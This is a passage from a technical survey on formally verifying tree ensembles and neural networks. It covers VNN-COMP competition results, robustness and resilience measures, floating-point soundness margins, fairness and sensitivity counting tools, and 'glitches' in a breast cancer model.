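Deeper layers make verifying a neural network even harder. Each tree takes the input directly, so a verifier can compute its leaf boxes independently of the other trees. A neuron in the third layer takes the outputs of the second, and the boundary between its active and inactive regions bends wherever an earlier neuron switches. The verifier therefore can't compute a fixed region for that neuron in advance and intersect it with others. Merging two trees yields another set of boxes, but there is no similarly efficient way to merge two neurons.

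Splitting the input region into smaller boxes works for networks with few inputs, since the linear bounds improve as the boxes shrink. PyRAT, a verifier based on abstract interpretation, does this for small problems. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, halving the range of every input once would create $2^{3072}$ boxes, so PyRAT splits on neurons instead for larger ReLU networks.

### What network verifiers can handle now

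VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost and give each question a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect result loses 150. α,β-CROWN came first of the seven tools ranked in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it won again, against twelve others, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, settled 3,108.

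The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
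| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Binarised traffic sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Neural network verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. When researchers first verified these networks, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions, and many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds.

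The number of parameters in a neural network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, just as the number of trees is for a tree ensemble. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, which compare parts of an image with each other, but α,β-CROWN answered every question about it. Some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to change. The questions about the transformers allowed every pixel to change, though only by 1/255 of the range, and transformers use operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than ReLUs are.

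The Relusplitter benchmark varies how hard a network is to verify without changing its outputs, by rewriting the network so that fewer neurons are stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 questions, which covered both original and rewritten networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without branching, settled 43%.

Across the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to its 1,982. Branching therefore matters far more for finding proofs than for finding counterexamples. These figures understate how well simple bounds do on typical inputs, because the designers of several image benchmarks removed the images that basic linear bounds could already prove robust.

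Tree verifiers work on much smaller models than network verifiers do. The 300-tree HIGGS model, which took over an hour per input to verify exactly but about a second to bound, has at most about 150,000 thresholds and leaf values, roughly a thousandth of VGG16's parameters. The radii used for trees and networks overlap. VoTE and Silva were tested on digits with a radius of 1/255 per pixel, as in the transformer benchmark, while robustly trained trees have been proved robust at 0.2 or more. But these tree results are for digits with mostly black or white pixels, and the network benchmarks use colour photographs, so neither the radii nor the times show which kind of model is easier to verify.

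### No shared test for tree verifiers

VNN-COMP doesn't cover trees. Its tools read networks in the ONNX format and questions about them in the VNN-LIB format. ONNX defines operators for tree ensembles, but every benchmark Ladner and colleagues describe is a neural network. The 2025 competition used the same formats. VNN-LIB 2.0, new in 2026, can also express questions about several runs of a network, such as whether raising one input can ever lower the output. Kumar asked that question about earthquake models.

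No one appears to run a competition specifically for tree verifiers. Their developers often use the same datasets, such as MNIST, but train their own models, and the choice of model can decide the result of a comparison, as the two comparisons of Silva and VoTE suggest. Apart from image datasets, aircraft collision avoidance may be the closest thing to a common task for tree and neural network verification. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained boosted trees for it.

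A shared benchmark also exposes errors. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. SAT ReLU helps catch these errors because its designers know every answer in advance. Kantchelian and colleagues' encoding of 3-SAT could be used to test tree verifiers in the same way.

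When the correct answers aren't known, a false claim of robustness can go unnoticed. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 images were robust, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The scoring counts a claim of robustness as wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which an attack had found one. ACT may be right about all 200, but its score doesn't show that it is. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is for tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

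Even a counterexample can be disputed. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the stated limits, so one tool could prove a claim while another gave a counterexample slightly outside the allowed region, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns points for the counterexample, but it no longer counts against another tool's proof.

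### Are trees less robust than other models?

Kantchelian and colleagues compared the boosted trees and the random forest with five other models on handwritten 2s and 6s. The others were two linear models, a neural network with three hidden layers, an RBF-SVM (which classifies an image by its similarity to certain training images), and a shallow network called CPM, which takes the largest of 30 linear functions for each class. The boosted trees and the forest were the easiest to evade under all four distances, and the RBF-SVM appeared to be the hardest. They concluded that boosted trees are even more susceptible to evasion than neural networks.

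However, they measured the distances in two ways:

| Model | Test error | How they found the distances |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 0.20% | exact |
| CPM | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | 0.25% | attack, so only an upper bound |
| RBF-SVM | 0.25% | attack, so only an upper bound |

The comparison with the neural network and the RBF-SVM is therefore inconclusive. An attack may have missed closer adversarial inputs, and the true distances could be as small as those for the trees. The attack used for most distances follows the slope of the model's output, which works much better on smooth models than on step functions. The error may well be modest, but it can't be determined from the published figures. The network has only 150 hidden neurons, so today's verifiers could probably compute the missing lower bounds.

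The comparison with CPM is sound because its distances are exact and it is as accurate as the forest. CPM was harder to evade than either tree ensemble. It also performed much like the deeper network, which makes the original conclusion more plausible but does not prove it. The linear models were also harder to evade than the tree ensembles, but they made at least six times as many errors.

The hardened boosted model's lead over the RBF-SVM under $L_0$ is uncertain too, because both distances are upper bounds.

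Kantchelian and colleagues found that, on 100 images of two digits, their normally trained trees were more brittle than a shallow network of equal accuracy. They tuned every model for test error alone, so the result applies to these particular models and doesn't show how robust each kind of model can become when robustness is the aim.

### Provable error on images

Andriushchenko and Hein address that question with the boosted trees that they trained against a provable bound:

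| Dataset | $L_\infty$ radius | Verified error | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 23.2% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.7% | 25.3% |

They describe these 2019 results as competitive with those of provably robust convolutional networks, then the standard type of network for images. So trees trained for robustness don't have the brittleness of normally trained trees.

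Networks have since come to outperform tree ensembles on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained convolutional networks with a recent method for provable robustness and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per model, with up to 1,000 seconds for each.

| $L_\infty$ radius | Network | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Out of time |
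|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At radius 8/255, the better network has a verified accuracy of 35.5%, about ten percentage points more than the boosted trees. Both figures are lower bounds, but Andriushchenko and Hein found the bound for their trees to be quite tight, so looseness in it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Verifying the trees takes far less computation, since it needs only one pass through the ensemble per image. The trees date from 2019 and the networks from 2026, so newer training methods for trees might narrow the gap.

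The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 probably differ because of how their pixel values are distributed. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so if a tree splits such a pixel at 0.5, a change of 0.3 can't move it across the threshold. Pixel values in CIFAR-10's photographs are spread over the whole range, so many of them lie close to any threshold a tree could use. A convolutional network also combines neighbouring pixels, while each split in a tree tests only one.

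At radius 2/255, we can't tell which network is more robust because the verifier runs out of time on some images. If every undecided image turned out to be robust, the standard network would reach 72.6% and the wide one 74.6%. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for this kind of training, because a more robust network has limited practical value if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time. Large-spread tree ensembles avoid this bottleneck under $L_\infty$, where their check is exact and fast.

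Both comparisons between trees and networks use images, which favour convolutional networks because they combine neighbouring pixels. Trees are most popular for tabular data such as loan applications, where adjacent columns have no such spatial relationship. The image results therefore don't show which model would be more robust on tabular data. To find out, one would have to train both for robustness on the same tabular data, match their accuracy, and compare proofs at the same radius.

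## What does a proof about one input leave out?

Rounding can make a deployed model disagree with the verifier's formula even at a single threshold. For example, 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.1000000015. Suppose a split uses that number as its threshold and sends smaller inputs left. An exact solver sends 0.1 left, but a library that first rounds the input to 32 bits sends it right, because the rounded input equals the threshold.

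This can happen only if an input, or the edge of the region, lies within a few billionths of a threshold. That is more common than it sounds, because some learners take thresholds directly from values in the training data, and the same values recur in the test data. Kumar's rounding to 32 bits prevents the mismatch for single inputs. For a region, one should also round the edges outwards.

### When a safety margin matters

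Kantchelian and colleagues go 0.0001 past each threshold to allow for their MILP solver's numerical tolerance. This margin hardly matters for a model like the breast-cancer one, whose average $r^*$ is 0.21, but it is 13% of the 0.00076 average that Chen and colleagues later found for webspam.

Such an error can reverse the answer to a fixed-radius question. Suppose the nearest adversarial input lies at $L_\infty$ distance 0.00076 and the radius is 0.0008. A program that adds the margin computes a distance of 0.00086 and wrongly reports that the region is safe. To stay sound, one has to subtract the margin from the computed distance and claim only the result as a safe radius. Under $L_1$, the margin has to be subtracted once for every changed feature.

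The margin can also skip a whole cell. The HIGGS model can have about 2,700 thresholds per feature. If they were all different and fell at random between 0 and 1, about a quarter of neighbouring pairs would be less than 0.0001 apart. An input placed 0.0001 past the lower threshold of such a pair would also be past the upper one, possibly in a different class. Kantchelian and colleagues' encoding still includes these narrow cells, because its variables record only which split conditions hold. A program that instead used a variable for the feature's value and required it to clear each threshold by 0.0001 would miss them, so its proof that a region contains no adversarial input could be wrong.

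The condition on the score needs similar care. If the program looks for a score of at least 0.001, any input it finds is likely to remain adversarial after rounding, but the search leaves out inputs that score between 0 and 0.001. This suits an attack. A proof needs the margin on the other side of 0. Adding $K$ leaf values in 32-bit arithmetic causes an error of at most about

$$(K-1)\cdot 2^{-24}\cdot \sum_{k=1}^{K} |v_k|.$$

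For 1,000 trees with leaf values between −0.1 and 0.1, rounding changes the sum by at most 0.006. If a verifier shows that no input in the region scores above −0.006, this rounding can't invalidate the proof.

### One radius for unlike features

In an image, every feature is a brightness, so a single $L_\infty$ radius means the same thing for all of them, but the features in a loan application have different units. Scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 makes the numbers comparable, but it doesn't make changes of the same size equally likely.

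*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* sets a separate tolerance for each feature, as a share of its range. One of its examples is a loan model with incomes from 0 to 1,000 and ages from 0 to 100. A tolerance of 10% allows a change of 100 in income and ten years in age, though a ten-year error in age would be unusual in an application. Extreme values can also widen the range. If one applicant earns 1,000 and nearly everyone else earns less than 100, a tolerance of 100 spans the incomes of almost the whole population.

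Categories have no natural distance between them. The loan model codes race as a number from 0 to 4, so an ordinary distance would put group 0 close to group 1 and far from group 4. The paper's experiments set the tolerance for categories to zero. This avoids meaningless distances, but the result doesn't cover a wrongly recorded occupation, which may be a more likely error than a small change in income.

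Features can also depend on each other. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, searched a breast cancer model for suspicious behaviour and printed one of the inputs they found. It gives the cell nuclei a mean area of 698.8 and a "worst" area of 653.59. In this dataset "worst" means the average of the three largest values, which can't be below the mean. The input also gives the radius a standard error of −0.6, but a standard error can't be negative.

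Limiting the range of each feature would exclude the negative standard error. The areas need a condition that links two features, and the inputs that satisfy it do not form a box. An SMT formula can include such a condition directly, but the merging verifier would need an extra check for each clique, as it does under $L_1$.

A proof of robustness that ignores these conditions is still valid, because it covers all the possible inputs along with some impossible ones. But ignoring them can make $r^*$ too small and produce counterexamples that could never occur. Cost-weighted distances and attackers written as programs describe realistic changes better, if someone can supply the right costs or rules.

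### Test sets that could have been drawn instead

Verified accuracy depends on which inputs are in the test set. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues illustrate this in *Beyond Robustness* (2021) with a small tree and two test sets of ten points each. The points in one set lie close to those in the other, and the tree classifies nine of ten correctly in each. But it is robust at seven points in one set and four in the other.

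Resilience is a stricter measure. A model is resilient at a test input if it classifies that input correctly and no permitted attack changes its prediction, either there or at any other input in a neighbourhood around it. The definition doesn't use the neighbours' true classes, because nobody has labelled them.

Take tree A of the example on its own, with an attacker who can change one feature by up to 1. The tree is unstable in these regions:

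| Leaf without an attack | Unstable region | Attack that changes the class |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | $2 < x_1 \le 3$, $x_2 \le 4$ | raise $x_1$ past 3 |
| +2 | $3 < x_1 \le 4$, $x_2 \le 4$ | lower $x_1$ to 3 or less |
| +2 | $x_1 > 3$, $3 < x_2 \le 4$ | raise $x_2$ past 4 |
| −1 | $x_1 > 3$, $4 < x_2 \le 5$ | lower $x_2$ to 4 or less |

The tree is stable at $(2, 2.5)$ because raising $x_1$ by 1 gives exactly 3, which still goes left. The same attack succeeds at $(2.01, 2.5)$. So if the negative class is correct, the tree is robust at $(2, 2.5)$ but not resilient there, however small the neighbourhood.

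Calzavara and colleagues compute such regions from the model, without test data. For a single tree, they record which inputs can reach each node without an attack, which can reach it under attack, and how much of the attacker's budget the attack uses. An input is in an unstable region if it normally reaches a leaf of one class and an attack can move it to a leaf of another.

For a voting forest, the analysis starts with all the regions where at least one tree is unstable, because the forest's prediction can't change unless some tree's does. For each region, it finds which classes the forest can predict before and after the attack. If only one class is possible and it is the same both times, the analysis discards the region. If the possible classes overlap in any other way, it splits the region and tries again. Any region still undecided when the analysis stops counts as unstable, so the analysis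 can understate resilience but never overstate it.

They tested trees and small forests, trained normally or with TREANT, on three datasets against an attacker who could change one feature by 0.03 to 0.15 of its range. They also checked whether the model was robust at 100 random neighbours of each test input. The share of inputs for which it was robust at all 100 is an upper bound on resilience, while the analysis gives a lower bound.

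| Model | Neighbourhood radius | Accuracy | Robust | Resilient, upper bound | Resilient, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes, ordinary forest, 9 trees | 0.01 | 74.7% | 65.6% | 62.3% | 61.7% |
| cod-rna, ordinary tree, depth 5 | 0.01 | 87.4% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 33.0% |
| breast-cancer, ordinary tree, depth 5 | 0.05 | 95.6% | 91.1% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| breast-cancer, TREANT tree, depth 5 | 0.05 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

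The paper states that the gap between robustness and resilience reaches 0.10 in some cases, but its results include a gap of 0.148 for the TREANT tree above. That tree is more robust than the ordinary one but less resilient. A plausible reason is that training against an attack of fixed size rewards thresholds just out of the attacker's reach from the training data, and an attacker starting from a slightly different input can cross them.

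The analysis took seconds for a forest of nine trees of depth 3 and about 16 minutes for 17 trees, using 20 threads, which is slow for such small models. For a given test set, an ordinary verifier could also check resilience. If the model is stable at every input in the neighbourhood, all of those inputs must have the same class, because a chain of small one-feature changes connects them. So if an attacker can change one feature by up to $\delta$ and the neighbourhood has $L_\infty$ radius $\rho$, the verifier only has to prove that the class is constant in $d$ boxes, one per feature. Each box extends $\rho + \delta$ from the test input in one feature and $\rho$ in the others. If the attacker can change every feature, one box is enough, and resilience is the same as robustness at radius $\rho + \delta$.

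Calzavara and colleagues point out that a map of the unstable regions could also let a model return no prediction whenever an input falls into one of them.

### Features that should not decide the outcome

Resilience still covers only inputs near the test inputs. A bank that wants to show that gender never decides a loan needs a result about all possible applicants. An ensemble is *sensitive* to a set of features if two inputs anywhere in the input space differ only in those features and get different classes. Practical versions of this definition also require a large difference in score, to exclude borderline cases.

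In the three-tree example, no change to $x_2$ alone can make $(2, 2.5)$ positive. But the model is sensitive to $x_2$, because $(4, 4.5)$ scores −1 and $(4, 6)$ scores +1. A verifier that checks only inputs near $(2, 2.5)$ can't detect this.

Ahmad and colleagues (ICLR 2025) proved that finding such a pair is NP-hard, according to *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026). We can see why by adding a feature $s$ and a tree to the 3-SAT ensemble. The new tree adds 0 if $s$ is at most 0.5 and $-(m+1)$ otherwise, where $m$ is the number of clauses. An assignment that satisfies every clause scores $m$ with $s = 0$ and $-1$ with $s = 1$. Any other assignment scores below 0 either way. The ensemble is therefore sensitive to $s$ exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

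Ahmad and colleagues solve the problem with a pseudo-Boolean solver, which handles linear inequalities over yes/no variables. According to Naik and colleagues, Ahmad's tool could find sensitive pairs in reasonably large ensembles. A later framework uses an optimized MILP instead and handles larger models and more than two classes. It also looks for pairs that resemble the real data, which reduces the risk of reporting two applicants who could not exist.

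### Counting the sensitive regions

One sensitive pair might be a rare exception or a sign of a widespread problem. Naik and colleagues therefore count the cells in which the model is sensitive, meaning that the score changes by more than $G$ when the chosen features cross at most $d$ thresholds and all the others stay the same.

For $x_2$ in the example, with $d = 1$ and $G = 1.5$, seven of the nine cells count. For instance, the bottom left cell scores −6 and the cell above it scores −3. Only two of the seven can change class by crossing one threshold, so the count depends heavily on how $G$ compares with the leaf values.

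For each permitted pair of settings of the chosen features, the tool XCount fixes those features and removes the branches that become unreachable. It represents the difference between the two resulting scores as an algebraic decision diagram, a graph that stores repeated parts of a function only once. Each diagram shows which settings of the other features produce a large enough difference. The same cell can appear in several diagrams, so XCount uses random sampling to estimate the total number of distinct cells. In the experiments, the estimate had to be within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability.

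Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using models of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. Each problem involved one feature that could cross one threshold. With limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB, XCount solved 1,552 of them. The next best tool, an exact counter called Ganak, solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems for models with more than 400 different split conditions.

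In a separate test on census data, stronger regularization (a larger penalty on complicated trees) tended to reduce the number of sensitive cells and barely affected accuracy. Counting sensitive cells can therefore reveal differences between models with similar test accuracy.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But this percentage counts every cell of the space equally, whether the cell contains half of all applicants or none. Splitting a cell in two can also change the percentage without changing any prediction. A regulator who limited the share of sensitive cells would therefore still know little about how many people the model treats unfairly.

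### Measuring the share of unfair predictions

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* instead measures fairness as the share of the input space, by volume, in which the prediction stays the same when the protected attributes change freely and the other features change within their tolerances. It considers only inputs for which the model's confidence exceeds a chosen level. Without this limit, a model would almost always fail somewhere when continuous features can change slightly, because nearly identical inputs lie on either side of any class boundary.

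The paper's tool, BoxQTE, uses Z3 to find pairs of leaf combinations that contain a violation. For each pair, it works out the box of inputs affected, so one solver result can account for a whole region. It also keeps a lower and an upper bound on the fairness measure throughout the search. Let $V$ be the volume of the input space, $V_{\text{low}}$ the volume where BoxQTE has already found the confidence too low, $V_{\text{done}}$ the confident volume it has finished checking, and $V_{\text{bad}}$ the part of $V_{\text{done}}$ with violations. Then

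$$\frac{V_{\text{done}} - V_{\text{bad}}}{V - V_{\text{low}}} \;\le\; \text{fairness} \;\le\; \frac{V - V_{\text{low}} - V_{\text{bad}}}{V - V_{\text{low}}}.$$

Suppose the total volume is 100, of which 20 has low confidence. If BoxQTE has checked 60 of the remaining 80 and found violations in 6, fairness lies between 54/80 (67.5%), if everything unchecked is unfair, and 74/80 (92.5%), if everything unchecked is fair. BoxQTE checks the largest boxes first to narrow this range quickly.

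On GBDTs with 50 trees of depth 3, BoxQTE found the exact value in all 25 settings, in 131 seconds on average and at most 557. The best version of a more general method, which repeatedly halves regions that contain a violation, managed 9 of the 25 within ten minutes. These are some of BoxQTE's results when only the protected attribute could change and any confidence level counted:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Share of input space with violations | Time |
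|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | age | 8.2% | 102 s |
| German credit | gender | 2.2% | 31 s |
| Census income | age | 0.36% | 26 s |
| German credit | age | 0.04% | 27 s |

Violations as rare as those in the last row are hard to find by testing. The best of four testing tools found 1,930 examples in an hour. In 32 seconds, BoxQTE found its boxes and drew almost a million examples from them.

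Volume is still an imperfect substitute for a count of people, because it gives equal weight to every combination of attributes, including combinations that no applicant has. The models are also small, and the number of pairs of boxes to check grows steeply with the number of trees.

### Predictions that change and change back

A small $r^*$ doesn't always indicate a fault. If a university admits students above a certain grade, a model should give different results for students just above and just below that grade. It would be stranger if the model rejected students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepted one with 8.65. Chandra and colleagues call this second case a *glitch*.

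More precisely, a glitch consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in feature $i$, with $x$ in the middle, where the output rises and then falls or falls and then rises. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs:

$$\frac{\min\big(|F(x) - F(x^-)|,\; |F(x) - F(x^+)|\big)}{x_i^+ - x_i^-}.$$

The three-tree example has no glitches, because its score never falls when a feature rises. If we swap the two upper leaves of tree B, so it gives +4 for $4 < x_2 \le 5$ and +2 above 5, a glitch appears. At $x_1 = 4$, the score goes from −1 to +1 as $x_2$ passes 4, and back to −1 as it passes 5. Both jumps have size 2 and the outer inputs can be just over 1 apart, so the magnitude is about 2. From $r^*$ at $(4, 4.5)$ we can tell that a boundary is near, but not that another lies on the opposite side.

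Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even if no tree is deeper than 4. Chandra and colleagues' tool, Vikriti, extends Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP. It includes the model three times, once for each input, and requires the middle input to have a different class from the outer two. (The paper claims that the two thresholds involved must come from different trees, but a single tree that tests the same feature twice can have a glitch too.)

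Vikriti searched 15 models with 4 to 1,000 trees for a glitch with a magnitude of at least 0.001. It found one in 14 of them, in at most 438 seconds each. On the remaining model, which has 1,000 trees, the search reached the 5,000-second limit. Finding the *largest* glitch was harder. That search ran out of time on five models, though it still returned the largest glitch it had found.

Chandra and colleagues also compared glitches with ordinary robustness violations around sampled test inputs. They called a violation "anticipated" if training inputs of both classes lay within the same radius, because a class boundary is expected there. On a robustly trained diabetes model, 389 of 392 violations were anticipated, and Vikriti found 23 glitches. Glitches may therefore be a better guide to which parts of a model need attention, although some also lie where the training data contain both classes.

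In the breast cancer model, the predicted probability of cancer falls from 80% to 29% and then climbs back to 71% as the average number of concave points on the cell nuclei rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this is an anomaly. But this is the input with the negative standard error and the inconsistent areas, so no patient could have these exact values. Finding out whether the glitch could affect a real patient would require repeating the search with those impossible values ruled out.
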